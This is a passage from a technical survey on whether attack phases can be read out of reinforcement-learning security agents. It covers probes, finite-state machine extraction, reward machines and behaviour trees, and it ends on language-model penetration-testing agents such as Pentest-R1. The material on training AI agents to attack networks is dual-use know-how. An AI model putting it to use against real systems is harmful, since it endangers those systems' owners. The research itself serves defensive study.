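In layers near the output, the probes did worse on transformers trained for more than 100,000 steps. Kobayashi and colleagues do not explain this. A likely reason is that the last layer is used only to choose the next action, and longer training leaves less information about the subgoal there. The same phase probe could therefore give different results on an early and a late version of a policy, or on two layers of one version.

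They then tried to control behaviour through the activations. For each subgoal g, they trained a matrix U that changes the activations e in one layer:

new e = e + Ue.

Switching these matrices on in the right order made the transformer complete subgoals in new orders and in longer sequences than it had seen in training, with a high success rate. The matrices worked best near the middle of the network, although probes could still read the subgoal in later layers. This may be because the network has already turned the subgoal into a choice of action by the later layers, so a change there comes too late to affect that choice.

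This is weaker evidence than the Sokoban interventions that the network uses the subgoal decoded by the probe. Bush and colleagues took their patterns from probes trained only to read the plan, whereas Kobayashi and colleagues trained their matrices to produce the desired behaviour. Each matrix in the grid world takes about 8,000 numbers to specify, and it might steer the network through a pattern that never occurs without the intervention. The result shows that a subgoal can be imposed on the middle layers from outside, but not necessarily that the network chooses its actions using the subgoal that the probe reads.

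Another experiment needed no subgoal labels. A second network, the metacontroller, learned to steer the frozen model so that it predicted the experts' actions better. It could keep its current steering signal or switch to a new one:

z_t = β_t · (new signal) + (1 − β_t) · z_{t−1},

with β between 0 and 1. A value near 0 keeps the old signal, and a value near 1 replaces it. During training, the metacontroller saw the whole episode, including what happened later. Its switches coincided almost exactly with the moments when the expert moved on to a new subgoal, both in the grid world and in a version with a simulated four-legged robot. When the researchers trained both networks together instead of freezing the first, this pattern disappeared.

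Reusing signals that had been active when the robot reached a certain colour raised the rate at which it reached that colour in new situations from 23% to 36%. For a pair of colours that never followed each other in training, the rate rose from 10% to 24%. The signals therefore influenced the robot's behaviour but fell far short of full control. They were more useful as choices for further learning. Reinforcement learning that chose among signals instead of single actions solved tasks with a single reward at the end, where ordinary reinforcement learning failed.

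The transformer in these experiments initially learned to predict other agents' actions, without any reward, so its subgoal representation began as an estimate of what another agent was trying to do. In security, the transformer is closer to an observer watching an attacker than to a red agent trained by reward, although it can also act on a subgoal that someone supplies.

### What carries over to security agents

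A researcher can apply the procedure to a red agent with almost no changes, because its activations are as easy to record and edit as a Sokoban agent's. The Sokoban results show that training on reward alone can produce a plan that a linear probe can decode, so it is reasonable to look for similar plans in a red agent.

But a good result in Sokoban doesn't make one likely in a red agent. A short-sighted move in Sokoban can make the level unsolvable, while a failed exploit in NASim loses the agent only a few points. The DRC's repeated ticks also suit it to planning. It trained on 900,000 different levels, so it couldn't memorise solutions, whereas a red agent that always attacks the same computer network can memorise its moves. Bush and colleagues found some evidence of planning in another type of network and preliminary evidence in another game, but they leave open whether a generic agent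 can learn to plan in a generic environment.

Sokoban is also fully observed. In Taufeeque and colleagues' 2024 study, the probe for box pushes reached an F1 of 84.5% on a network without memory, which recomputed its plan at every step. A red agent that sees only its latest result can't recompute its plan this way, so a failed probe could mean that the agent forgot an earlier finding, never combined it with the others, or stored the combination in a nonlinear form. The Sokoban experiments offer little help in distinguishing these causes.

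The grid also helped a lot, because the researchers knew where in the memory to look for each square, and every board gave the probe 64 examples. Many security agents, by contrast, take one long list of numbers as input and mix all the hosts together in the first layer. A graph neural network like the one Nyberg and colleagues trained is a better candidate for probing, because it computes a separate set of activations for each host.

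With such a network, a researcher could copy Bush and colleagues' labels, marking each host with what the agent will do to it next. At step 4 of the three-host attack, the labels would be "never" for A, "search" for B and "connect" for C. They come straight from the action log, so nobody has to decide which tactic an action belongs to. Together they would show where the attack is going, which may be more useful than a single phase for the whole computer network.

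A researcher who wants to probe for the phase itself has to accept less exact labels than those for the direction a Sokoban box moves, because the label for step 5 of the three-host attack depends on what the labeller can see. If a tenth of the labels are wrong at random, a probe that reads the agent's phase perfectly will still agree with only about 90% of them. A partial solution, based on Kobayashi and colleagues' metacontroller, is to find the boundaries between stretches of behaviour first and have people name the stretches afterwards. The metacontroller worked in tasks that the researchers had built from clear subgoals, but an attack may not have such clean boundaries.

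The intervention would also need more care than in Sokoban, because a change of phase often changes the action too. Suppose a red agent sometimes finds a password before it finds an address. At the start it has neither, so it is in the discovery phase and about to search. The researcher overwrites the discovery pattern in its hidden state with the pattern for credential access, the phase in which the agent normally has an address but no password. The next action should stay the same, since both phases call for a search. If the search then finds a password, an unaltered agent would keep looking for an address. An agent that uses the phase, and whose hidden state keeps the change, should instead try to connect to a host it has never found.

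## Controlled experiments: recurrent policies converted into finite-state machines

A researcher needs phase labels from the start to train a linear probe. They can instead convert a recurrent policy into a finite-state machine, which has a limited set of states and rules for moving between them, and interpret the states afterwards. This looks well suited to attack phases because each state could be one phase and each transition a change of phase, such as the move from credential access to lateral movement when the agent finds a password.

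*Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) describes a simple way to convert a recurrent network that reads a string of symbols into a finite-state machine. The hidden state after each string counts as one state of the machine, and an arrow leads from it to the hidden state that follows the next symbol. When two hidden states become indistinguishable, they merge. If the network's task is to report whether it has read an odd or even number of 1s, an ideal network would end up with two states, "odd" and "even". But the hidden state of an agent in a complicated environment may never repeat exactly, so a researcher has to round it first.

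### Quantized bottleneck insertion

Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, introduced a method for rounding a trained policy's memory. They run the policy many times and record its hidden states and the features it computes from each observation. Then they train two autoencoders, one on the hidden states and one on the features. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a code and reconstructs the input from that code. Each unit of the code can only be −1, 0 or +1. Before rounding, each unit computes

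φ(x) = 1.5 tanh(x) + 0.5 tanh(−3x),

which is flat around zero, so that training can produce 0 as easily as the other two values.

Next, Koul and colleagues insert the autoencoders into the policy. At each step, one autoencoder encodes the hidden state and reconstructs it from the code, so only the information in the code carries over to the next step. If reconstruction errors make the altered policy play worse, the researchers fine-tune it to match the original policy's action probabilities.

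They then run the altered policy and record which code follows each pair of code and observation. The table defines a Moore machine, a finite-state machine in which each state has exactly one action. Finally, a standard algorithm minimizes the machine by merging states that have the same action and lead to equivalent states after every observation.

Koul and colleagues first tested the conversion on tasks where they knew the correct machine. In one family, the agent had to choose the action that matched a hidden mode. When the current observation revealed the mode, minimization reduced the machine from six or seven states to four, one per action. When the observations revealed nothing and the agent had to count steps, minimization produced a ten-state counter. In nearly all cases, the minimized machine was the smallest correct one.

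But the size of the code can matter a lot. In one of seven tasks that required the network to recognise strings of 0s and 1s, a code of 16 units produced a perfect machine with four states, while a code of eight units produced one with 115 states and 96% accuracy. A researcher who saw only the larger machine might conclude that the network's memory was complicated, when the rounding had caused most of the complexity.

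They also converted policies for six Atari games. The ranges cover four combinations of code sizes:

| Game | Score of original policy | Score of machine | States before minimization | States after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26–49 | 24–33 |
| Boxing | 100 | 97–100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 |
| Breakout | 773 | 377–423 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 |
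| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 |

Some of these machines show how the policy uses its memory. In Pong, the next state depends only on the current observation, so the policy needs no memory. The Bowling machine has only one observation symbol. The policy therefore ignores the screen and plays a fixed sequence of actions, which wasn't obvious from watching it play.

In Breakout, the player has to press a button to continue after clearing the first board. The finite-state machine never pressed it, and the game timed out. Koul and colleagues attribute the losses in both Breakout and Space Invaders to poor reconstruction of rare situations. If a red agent rarely needs to escalate its privileges, the autoencoder could lose that phase in the same way, while reproducing the rest of the attack well.

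### The three-host attack as a machine

Suppose a recurrent agent always carries out the nine-step attack on the three-host network, and its hidden state has a different code at every step. Before minimization, the machine is a chain of nine states. Minimization can reduce it to five:

| State | Action | Steps | Phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search | 1, 2 | Discovery, credential access |
| 2 | Connect | 3 | Lateral movement |
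| 3 | Search | 4, 5, 7 | Discovery, credential access |
| 4 | Connect | 8 | Lateral movement |
| 5 | Elevate | 6, 9 | Privilege escalation |

Discovery and credential access share one state, since the agent never needs to tell them apart. Lateral movement has two states because each connection requires a different next move. The machine plays perfectly, but its states identify the phase at only 7 of the 9 steps, no better than the agent's actions do.

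Another five-state machine also fits, with steps 1, 2, 4 and 5 in one search state and step 7 in a state by itself. Both machines reproduce the nine steps because the recorded attack doesn't show what the agent would do if, for example, the search at step 5 found a password. When a table has gaps like this, the minimization algorithm can fill them in whatever way gives a smaller machine.

The two finite-state machines behave differently on a slightly changed computer network, where the password for host C can be obtained from host B without administrator rights. The machine in the table connects to C and elevates its rights there. The alternative machine treats that connection as its first, so it starts searching C and never finishes the attack. Neither result shows what the original neural network would have done.

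### Keeping the decision points

*Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Danesh, Koul and colleagues, 2021) found the minimized machines hard to interpret. A single state in the minimal Pong machine covered screens that a person would see as unrelated. In Ms. Pac-Man, one state covered the start of the game, a moment of safety, a moment when a ghost was close, and a board with almost nothing left to eat. Minimization preserves the policy's actions, but it does not group situations by their meaning.

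Merging can also make a policy look more responsive than it is. Before minimization, the Boxing machine had more than 1,000 states and played one long sequence. It had no decision points, which are states where the next state depends on the observation. After minimization, it had 14 or 19 states, depending on the code size, and all of them were decision points. Merging has the same effect in the three-host attack, where the nine-state chain has no branches but both search states in the five-state machine branch.

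Danesh and colleagues therefore start from the unminimized machine and simplify only how it is drawn. They replace a run of states without branches with one arrow, unroll loops that the agent goes around only once per visit, and combine parallel arrows between the same two states. They also collapse the periods at the start and end of a game when actions have no effect. The resulting diagram consists mostly of decision points. To see what drives each decision, they use a version of integrated gradients to compare two observations that lead to different branches.

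For Pong, this left one decision point, at the start of each round, with three possible routes. The observations that led to different routes were almost identical. They differed because the ball starts in a slightly different place in odd and even rounds, a difference with no obvious strategic value.

To test whether such decisions mattered, they removed branches one at a time, starting with the least used, and kept each cut if the score didn't drop, a method they call functional pruning. In all seven Atari games, they could remove every decision point without lowering the score. Each policy could therefore get its usual score with a fixed sequence of actions, even if it normally reacted to the screen.

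Koul and colleagues concluded that their Pong policy needed no memory, whereas Danesh and colleagues found that theirs needed no observations. Both findings can be true because the games were deterministic, so the same actions always led to the same screens. The screen therefore showed how far the game had progressed, and the number of steps was enough to predict the screen. Similarly, a finite-state machine extracted from a red agent that has memorised its moves could track the step number instead of the attack phase.

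The three control tasks, which included randomness, gave different results. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the pruned machine kept two decision points and a perfect score. It pushed left until the pole's velocity passed a threshold, then switched to pushing right. The machine for Acrobot, a two-part pendulum, alternated between two directions of force to build momentum. These states are easy to name, but each corresponds to a single action, so an action log would show much the same pattern.

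In Lunar Lander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, pruning removed few decision points. One machine kept 184 of 195, and the other kept 230 of 249. Minimization reduced the machines to 41 and 19 states, but their scores fell from 180 to 165 and from 205 to 147. The scores may have fallen because the agent met observations missing from the table, and merging states filled in the missing entries badly.

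Danesh and colleagues also added randomness to Atari games, and different episodes then passed through mostly different states. They suggest that the method may need improvement, or that the policies may have stored many separate action sequences, in which case there would be few shared phases to find.

### A routine that engineers recognised

In *A²*, Lu and Liu (2019) extracted a finite-state machine from a controller for a simulated underwater platform. The controller tries to hold the platform in place against periodic forces whose peaks exceed the maximum output of its thrusters by 30% to 50%. The pattern of the forces differs in each episode, and the controller has to infer it from how the platform moves.

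The thrusters can produce any force within their limits, so Lu and Liu had to round the actions as well as the hidden state. With three code units for the actions, the penalty for being off position nearly doubled. With four units, which allowed 81 actions, performance stayed within about 10% of the original policy's. After they also rounded the hidden state, the average reward was about 12% worse than the original policy's.

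Across 400 episodes, the hidden state took on 16,931 different codes. Minimization reduced these to 114 states (91 elsewhere in the paper), still too many to interpret. Keeping only the states that the controller visited in at least 17 of 20 episodes left six: the starting state and five in which the thrusters ran at full power in different directions.

In 14 of the 20 episodes, the controller settled into a repeating cycle among these states, in time with the forces on the platform. The extraction revealed a pattern that nobody had programmed into the network. Lu and Liu recognised it from hybrid control, where engineers design controllers that switch between modes for systems that often reach their limits.

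This is encouraging for attack phases, but the match is weaker than it appears. Each of the five full-power states has a different action, so a log of the thrusters would also show the cycle. A controller countering a periodic force also has to respond periodically, whatever its network represents. The cycle explains only part of the controller's behaviour, because six episodes showed no clear cycle and selecting the key states removed everything that happened between them.

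### Newer ways to extract a machine

Each unit has three possible values, so the number of possible codes is 3 to the power of the number of units (*Pessimistic Iterative Planning with RNNs for Robust POMDPs*, 2024), which is 6,561 for eight units and about 3 × 10³⁰ for 64. Most of these codes never occur, but the researcher can't directly choose how many do.

*Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training a second network to imitate the policy with a chosen number of memory states. The paper also tests an older algorithm, Alergia, which arranges recorded episodes in a tree and merges branches whose later behaviour is statistically similar. In a task with 314,000 states, the original policy succeeded about 85% of the time and a controller with three memory states about 84%. Standard software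 could calculate the controller's success rate exactly, which is impractical for the original network.

Three memory states don't imply three phases, because these controllers choose each action from the memory state and the current observation together. One bit of memory is enough for the three-host attack, so such a controller needs only two memory states. Both extraction methods treat the policy as a black box, so they can work on any architecture, including a transformer. However, the extracted machine describes the policy's behaviour, and its states need not correspond to anything in the network's activations.

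Another approach builds the machine by testing it. In *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* (2026), an algorithm proposes a machine, looks for a trajectory that doesn't fit it, and revises the machine. A researcher can also give the policy a discrete memory from the start. *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (2026) describes an imitation policy whose only memory is a discrete code, with a training penalty for storing information that the current observation doesn't contain. The penalty should make the machine smaller, but it would also make the policy more likely to merge phases that call for the same actions.

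*Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) gives the clearest example of attaching phases to extracted states. They trained small recurrent controllers to imitate an expert program that did arithmetic on a grid. The training data included the program's reads, writes and moves, but not its internal state. To extract a machine, they grouped hidden states that lay within a set distance of each other, then merged groups until each had only one successor for each symbol. If the merging led to a contradiction, they halved the distance and started again.

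Papazov and colleagues then matched each extracted state, together with the contents of the grid, to a phase of the known algorithm. They proved that the match holds at the start and that every permitted transition produces the right action and preserves the match. By induction, it holds for inputs of any length. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, generated the proofs, which Papazov and colleagues verified. The proof doesn't require the extracted machine to have the same number of states as the expert program.

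Papazov and colleagues also show why a proof was necessary. The expert program for binary addition has 11 states, and they constructed a faulty 14-state machine that matches it on every training-length input, up to three digits, but stops too early on some longer ones. More generally, they prove that no algorithm can take any two machines of this kind and calculate an input length such that, if the machines agree on all inputs up to that length, they agree on all inputs.

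### When a machine state can have a phase name

A proof like this requires comparing the machine with a known algorithm, which a red agent trained by reward doesn't have. Its designers could still apply the same standard to recorded attacks. To call a state "credential access", they would check that the agent has an address but no password whenever the machine is in that state. They would also check that the machine leaves the state when the agent's need changes, for example by moving to a lateral movement state when the agent finds a password.

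State 3 in the three-host machine fails this test because it includes step 4, when the agent has no address for C. "Searching after the first connection" would be an accurate name, but it isn't a tactic in ATT&CK. States 2 and 4 both pass as lateral movement, and two states can share a name. But the name adds little if the state's action already identifies the phase, as it does here.

The machine also has to reproduce the agent's behaviour in every phase, including rare ones, so the researcher should compare its actions with the original policy's separately for each phase, in episodes that she didn't use to build the machine. If she fine-tuned the policy after adding the autoencoders, she should compare the machine with the policy from before fine-tuning, since fine-tuning may have changed how the network uses its memory.

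Large action spaces make the states harder to name because a Moore machine needs at least one state for every action the agent uses. A blue agent that used all 145 actions in CAGE Challenge 2 would need at least 145 states. A red agent that scans twenty hosts would need twenty scanning states, even if all of them belonged to the discovery phase. Removing the host from the action's name would let these states merge, but the machine would then need a separate rule for choosing the target.

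New network layouts are a more serious problem. In experiments where one policy had to handle thousands of versions of a task, Hudák and colleagues found that the extracted controller, which had a limited number of memory states, fell further behind as the policy improved. An imitation network without that limit kept up with the policy, so the limit caused the gap. A red agent trained on changing computer networks may likewise store both the layout and its progress in its hidden state. Its codes could then differ between computer networks even when the phase was the same.

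Lu and Liu's selection of frequently visited states would help find what the network layouts have in common. But if only a third of the layouts required privilege escalation, a rule that kept states visited in 85% of episodes would discard that phase. Selecting states for each phase from only the episodes that contain it would be better, although that again requires phase labels from the start.

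## Agents built to keep an explicit phase

A designer can also write the finite-state machine first and train the agent around it, instead of extracting a machine from a finished policy. A separate component then records the phase, so anyone can read it without decoding the network. Li and colleagues built their penetration-testing framework, DRLRM-PT, this way in response to the decoding problem they had described.

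### How a reward machine works

The readable component in DRLRM-PT is a reward machine, a finite-state machine that tracks which subtask is active and sets the reward accordingly. Li and colleagues define it as

R = ⟨P, L, U, u₀, δᵘ, δʳ⟩.

P is a set of events, U is the set of machine states, and u₀ is the state in which every attack starts. The labelling function L is an event detector, which compares the observations before and after an action and outputs the events that occurred. The function δᵘ gives the next machine state and δʳ gives the reward. After each action, the machine updates by

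uₜ₊₁ = δᵘ(uₜ, L(oₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁)),

where o is an observation and a is an action. Training changes none of these parts.

Six of the eight possible events are achievements based on ATT&CK's tactics: finding a new host, finding new credentials, connecting to a new host, gaining higher privileges, capturing a flag and reaching the final goal. The other two occur when the agent has unused credentials and when it has just tried to raise its privileges.

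The first machine has four states. It starts in "find credentials" and moves to "connect" when the agent finds some. When the agent gets onto a new host, the machine moves to "elevate". Once the agent has tried to raise its privileges there, the attack ends if the agent has reached its goal. Otherwise the machine returns to "connect" if the agent has unused credentials, or to "find credentials" if it doesn't. The agent earns 1 point each time it gains higher privileges on a host, and 10 points for reaching the goal.

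In the three-host attack, this machine would run as follows:

| Step | Action and result | Machine state | Event | Phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search A: address of B | Find credentials | None it uses | Discovery |
| 2 | Search A: password for B | Find credentials | New credentials | Credential access |
| 3 | Connect to B | Connect | Connected | Lateral movement |
| 4 | Search B: address of C | Elevate | None it uses | Discovery |
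| 5 | Search B: refused | Elevate | None | Credential access |
| 6 | Elevate on B | Elevate | Elevated | Privilege escalation |
| 7 | Search B: password for C | Find credentials | New credentials | Credential access |
| 8 | Connect to C | Connect | Connected | Lateral movement |
| 9 | Elevate on C | Elevate | Elevated, goal reached | Privilege escalation |

The machine state matches the phase at six of the nine steps, whereas guessing the phase from the agent's next action would be right at seven. The machine has no state for discovery, so it can't match at step 1. At steps 4 and 5, the machine's subtask is already to elevate, but the agent is still searching. The state shows what the designers want the agent to achieve next, which may differ from what the agent is doing.

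The second machine adds a "find a new host" state before "find credentials", so it has a state corresponding to each of the four phases. In the same attack, however, it would return to "find a new host" after step 6 and wait for the agent to find one, but the agent had already found C at step 4. The machine would stay in that state while the agent took over C, so the agent would never receive the 10 points.

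An agent that elevated its rights on B before searching it would collect the full reward, and it would finish in eight steps because it would avoid the refused search. In this case, the order built into the machine is also the better one. The problem may also have been rare in Li and colleagues' experiments, because new credentials in their simulator usually come with a new host, and the machine accepts both events at once.

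### One network for each subtask

DRLRM-PT trains a separate Q-network for every machine state except the last, which always has a value of zero. The current state determines which network chooses the action. If an action moves the machine from state u to state u′, training adjusts the network for u towards

Q_u(o, a) ← r + γ · max Q_u′(o′, a′),

where the maximum is over the next action a′. For example, elevating on C at step 9 is worth 10 points. Connecting to C at step 8 earns nothing immediately, so with a discount factor of 0.9 the "connect" network learns a value of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. The "find credentials" network then learns a value of 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 for the search at step 7. Each network can therefore learn to prepare for the next subtask, even though it never acts in it.

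Because the designers wrote the reward machine's rules, a program can calculate what an action would have earned in every other machine state and use the results to train all the networks. Li and colleagues write that their algorithm can train all the sub-policies simultaneously, but their pseudocode stores each experience with the machine state in which it occurred and appears to update only that state's network.

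The machine adds little information to what the agent can already see. Each observation includes the number of hosts found, which of them the agent fully controls, and whether it has used each credential. If the machine helps, it probably does so by dividing the learning problem into easier parts.

### Does more detailed knowledge help?

Li and colleagues tested both machines in CyberBattleSim, on a chain of hosts with a flag at the end and on a mesh where the agent can capture two of four flags. For comparison, they trained ordinary deep Q-networks (DQN) on each machine's rewards, without access to its state. Each agent trained for 100 episodes of up to 1,500 actions, followed by 50 evaluation episodes. The table gives the number of steps per episode, so lower is better:

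| Agent | Chain, training (mean) | Chain, evaluation (mean) | Mesh, training (median) | Mesh, evaluation (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine I, separate networks | 186 | 23.5 | 225 | 206 |
| Machine I, rewards only | 375 | 29.8 | 310 | 336 |
| Machine II, separate networks | 104 | 21.3 | 235 | 211 |
| Machine II, rewards only | 218 | 767.5 | 276 | 305 |

The agents with separate networks did better than their DQN counterparts in all eight comparisons. This is fairly good evidence that the design helps, though it doesn't show which part is responsible. Machine I uses three networks and machine II uses four, so these agents also had three or four times as many weights. A single network that received the machine state as an extra input would have been a useful control.

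Li and colleagues also conclude that more detailed domain knowledge improves performance, because machine II did better than machine I. In the chain, machine II was clearly better during training, but only about two steps better in evaluation. In the mesh, machine II had the lower mean in evaluation (295 steps against 329), but machine I had the lower median (206 against 211). Li and colleagues report neither repeated training runs nor significance tests.

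The results of the two DQN agents are a further reason for doubt. Li and colleagues write that all their agents receive the same reward for the same interaction. If so, the two DQN agents had the same algorithm and rewards, and only chance can explain why one needed 30 steps on the chain and the other 767. Chance could then easily explain the two-step difference between the machines too. If the rewards did differ, as they would in the three-host attack, the more detailed machine may have made the ordinary agent much worse.

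The average would also be close to 767 if half the evaluation episodes ran to the 1,500-step limit and the other half took about 30 steps. Li and colleagues note that this agent's results varied widely. Comparing the two machines would require several independently trained agents of each kind, and preferably a machine with the same number of states but less sensible rules.

### When the event detector is wrong

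A reward machine can record the wrong phase if its event detector makes a mistake. For example, if the detector misses the discovery of a new host, machine II stays in "find a new host", and the wrong network keeps choosing the actions. Li and colleagues did not test their agents with faulty detection. A different group, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), studied this problem outside security in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*. They point out that one detection error can affect all later machine states, because each state depends on the one before.

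An obvious remedy is to keep a probability for each machine state:

bₜ(u) = Σ bₜ₋₁(u′) · P(σ),

where the sum covers every previous state u′ and set of events σ that together lead to u. This still fails if the detector makes the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose a string in a file has a 60% chance of being a working password, and the agent reads the file three times. If the program treats the readings as independent, its confidence that the agent has found a password rises to 1 − 0.4³ ≈ 94%. But the string hasn't changed, so the probability should still be 60%.

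*Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022), an earlier study of the problem, found the same weakness in experiments. All the methods it tested were close to optimal with perfect event labels. When the labels contained errors, independent updating did poorly overall, while a version that accounted for how events depend on each other was much more robust.

Li, Chen and colleagues show that a model can avoid the problem by predicting the machine state directly from the whole history. But such a model is itself a phase decoder that reads observations instead of the policy's activations. Someone has to train it and check its accuracy, so building the phase into the agent no longer guarantees that the designers know it.

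When the machine's state is uncertain, the program also needs a rule for how much reward to give. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024) weights the bonus for progress in each state by the probability of that state. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) similarly defines the reward as an expected value. Suppose that gaining higher privileges in the "elevate" state earns 1 point. If the machine has a 70% probability of being in that state, and the privileges have definitely been gained, the reward would be 0.7 points.

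### Tracking several hosts at once

Even with perfect detection, a reward machine like those in DRLRM-PT has one state for the whole computer network, although the phase can differ from host to host. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos, 2026) addresses this with a behaviour tree, which divides a task into small behaviours. At each step, a program works through the tree from the top, and each behaviour returns success, failure or "running". A sequence node stops at the first child that fails, and a fallback node stops at the first that succeeds.

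Potteiger and colleagues used the tree to reward red agents in a version of CAGE Challenge 2 with additional attacker actions. Parallel branches can reward progress on several hosts at the same step. The policy's input also includes which of four sets of behaviours is active, and these sets correspond to stages of the attack. The researchers report that the tree's rewards produced more successful attackers than the original reward, and that including the active set in the input can speed up learning.

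Part of the phase is also built into the attacker's actions. The red agent can choose a single "progress attack" action for a host instead of choosing between scanning, exploiting and elevating, and the environment carries out whichever step comes next there. The policy can therefore take these steps in the right order without distinguishing them. If a probe fails to recover the phase from such an agent, the failure might reflect the design of the actions more than what reinforcement learning tends to produce.

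### Defenders with a controller

Several defenders in CAGE Challenge 2, including Foley and colleagues', divided the work more simply, with a controller that chooses among policies trained against different attackers. *Beyond CAGE* (Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues, 2022) calls this approach hierarchical PPO. A team from Cardiff University won the competition with such a defender, scoring −54.57, where 0 is a perfect defence. For comparison, an agent that Wolk and colleagues trained with noise-free observations and knowledge of the attacker's strategy scored −54.73.

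Such a controller identifies the attacker, not its phase. Wolk and colleagues also tried a hierarchy closer to a choice of tactic, in which one policy picks a kind of action, such as analysing or restoring, and another picks the host. It scored −120.15, worse than the organisers' basic PPO agent at −95.47, and lost most of its points in long games against the attacker that searches each subnet. An ensemble of ordinary policies that voted on each action came second with −57.14, so a good score did not require a readable hierarchy.

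The Cardiff defender identifies the attacker at the start and keeps the same policy for the rest of the game. In *Designing Robust Cyber-Defense Agents with Evolving Behavior Trees*, Potteiger, Samaddar and colleagues (2024) tested the Cardiff defender against an attacker that changes strategy between steps 10 and 30. Their own defender is a behaviour tree with a recurrent network that labels the attacker's strategy from the last five observations. It scored −19.56 on average, compared with −32.03 for the Cardiff defender and −17.84 for a defender that always knew when the attacker switched.

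These results show that a defender should keep checking which attacker it faces, but not that it needs a behaviour tree. The Cardiff defender might have gained as much by repeating its own selection during the game. Against attackers that never switched, the tree did slightly worse than the Cardiff defender. The researchers found the tree's structure with an evolutionary search in a simplified game about containing a fire, and the best result equalled a tree written by an expert.

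An operator can see from the tree when the defender deploys a decoy or changes its estimate of the attacker's strategy. The tree doesn't show why a policy restores one host instead of another, because neural networks still make those choices. The strategy label also doesn't identify the attack phase.

### A forest instead of a network

*Enhancing Red Team Agent Learning with the Kill Chain Catalyst Algorithm* (Horta, dos Santos and Goldschmidt, 2026) replaces the neural network with a random forest, in which 50 decision trees jointly choose the agent's next action. The algorithm trains only on steps that earned a positive reward. It uses a method for aligning DNA sequences to find actions that recur at the same point in different attacks, and uses the result to weight the training examples.

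In their main experiment, agents had to find two flags on a single server. Averaged over all of training, the forest needed 16.6 steps, while four neural methods needed 45 to 49. But each agent trained for at most 2,500 steps (50 episodes of 50 steps). On a different task, Simon and colleagues' best PPO agent took about a million steps to settle on a good policy. The experiment therefore shows that the forest learns quickly, but it doesn't show how the methods would compare after longer training.

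Horta and colleagues argue that the policy is easier to interpret because decision trees follow explicit rules. They don't show a tree from a trained agent or identify attack phases in one. A person could follow the rules of a single tree, but combining the results of 50 trees is much harder.

The agent's input includes the tactic of its last action. In the three-host attack, that tactic is never the current phase, because the phase changes at every step. For example, an agent that has just connected to B should next look for the address of C.

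### A stage machine around a language model

*RefPentester* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2025), by the three-person DRLRM-PT team and a fourth colleague, describes a system that advises a human tester and also keeps an explicit phase. It uses a machine with seven stages: information gathering, vulnerability identification, exploitation, post-exploitation, capturing the flag, documentation and a final stage that ends the test. A language model reads a log of earlier steps and decides which event has occurred, and the machine then sets the stage. The system uses the stage to look up suitable tactics and techniques, which the model turns into instructions for the tester.

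Dai and colleagues compared RefPentester with GPT-4o, the OpenAI model it was built on, in three runs each on one practice machine. RefPentester found all six flags across its three runs and GPT-4o found five, so the reported advantage of 16.7 percentage points comes from a single flag. The success rates for individual stages, which were based on how many attempts each system needed, differed more. For vulnerability identification, RefPentester scored 87.5% and GPT-4o 35.7%. Dai and colleagues left ablation experiments for future work, so the improvement could come from the explicit phase, the information the system looks up, or its record of past failures.

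The paper doesn't report how often the language model identified the event correctly. As with any reward machine, a misidentified event would put the wrong stage in the record. If the model labels a harmless feature as a vulnerability, the machine moves to exploitation and has no direct route back to the earlier stages. The test ends if five attempts in a row fail to change the stage, whereas a human tester would probably go back and look for another weakness.

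### Built-in phases and decoded phases

The effect of a phase built into an agent's controller on its behaviour is easy to test. In DRLRM-PT, a researcher can overwrite the machine state, and a different Q-network will choose the next action. This avoids the search for the right direction in the activations that the Sokoban experiments needed. The action may stay the same, since two networks can learn the same response to an observation. Comparing the networks' choices on many recorded observations would show how much the agent's behaviour depends on the machine.

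But the decoding problem remains within each subtask. In "find credentials", the machine doesn't show which host the agent is targeting or whether it is working towards the database. The "elevate" network can also spend several steps searching, as it does in the three-host attack. A researcher would have to examine its activations, as with any other policy, to find out whether it distinguishes those steps from the final attempt to elevate.

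The designers' choice of phases can also affect which attacks the agent learns. DRLRM-PT allows any action in any state, so an agent could find a route the designers didn't expect. However, the machine may not reward that route, as when the agent finds C too early for machine II. Training would then favour the expected order even where another was faster. Decoding the phase from an ordinary agent would avoid this restriction, since the researcher would choose the labels after training.

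A reward machine could also provide labels for a probe. A researcher could run one alongside an ordinary agent, hide the machine's state from the agent, and train a probe to predict that state from the agent's activations. Li and colleagues' DQN agents would be good candidates because they trained on the machine's rewards but never saw its state. If a probe predicted the state better from their activations than from their observations, that would suggest the networks had learned to compute something like the designers' phases. Li and colleagues report no such test.

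## Language-model agents that write down their stage

A Q-network outputs only a score for each action, but a penetration-testing agent built on a language model can state its current stage in text, which anyone can read without decoding the network. For example, the agent can write that it needs a password for the file server and then issue a command to look for one. RefPentester instead used a separate component to keep track of the stage.

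However, the stage a model writes down may not explain the command it chooses, even though the same network produces both. The model could write "credential access" because that phrase often appears at this point in the reports it was trained on, while its choice of command depends only on the last error message.

### What Pentest-R1's reward pays for

In *Pentest-R1*, Kong, Hu and colleagues (2025) used two stages of reinforcement learning to train an open-weight language model with 8 billion parameters to attack practice machines.

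In the offline stage, the model learned from more than 500 published walkthroughs, in which experts describe how they broke into such machines. Kong and colleagues extracted the commands and their results. The walkthroughs didn't supply a thought for every command, so another language model wrote a plausible one for each, and people proofread the results. This produced about 14,000 examples. In each, the model saw the walkthrough so far and wrote the next thought and command. Its reward had four parts:

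| What the reply contains | Reward |
|---|---|
| A thinking block | 0.3 |
| A step header in the required form | 0.3 |
| The same step number as the walkthrough | 0.2 |
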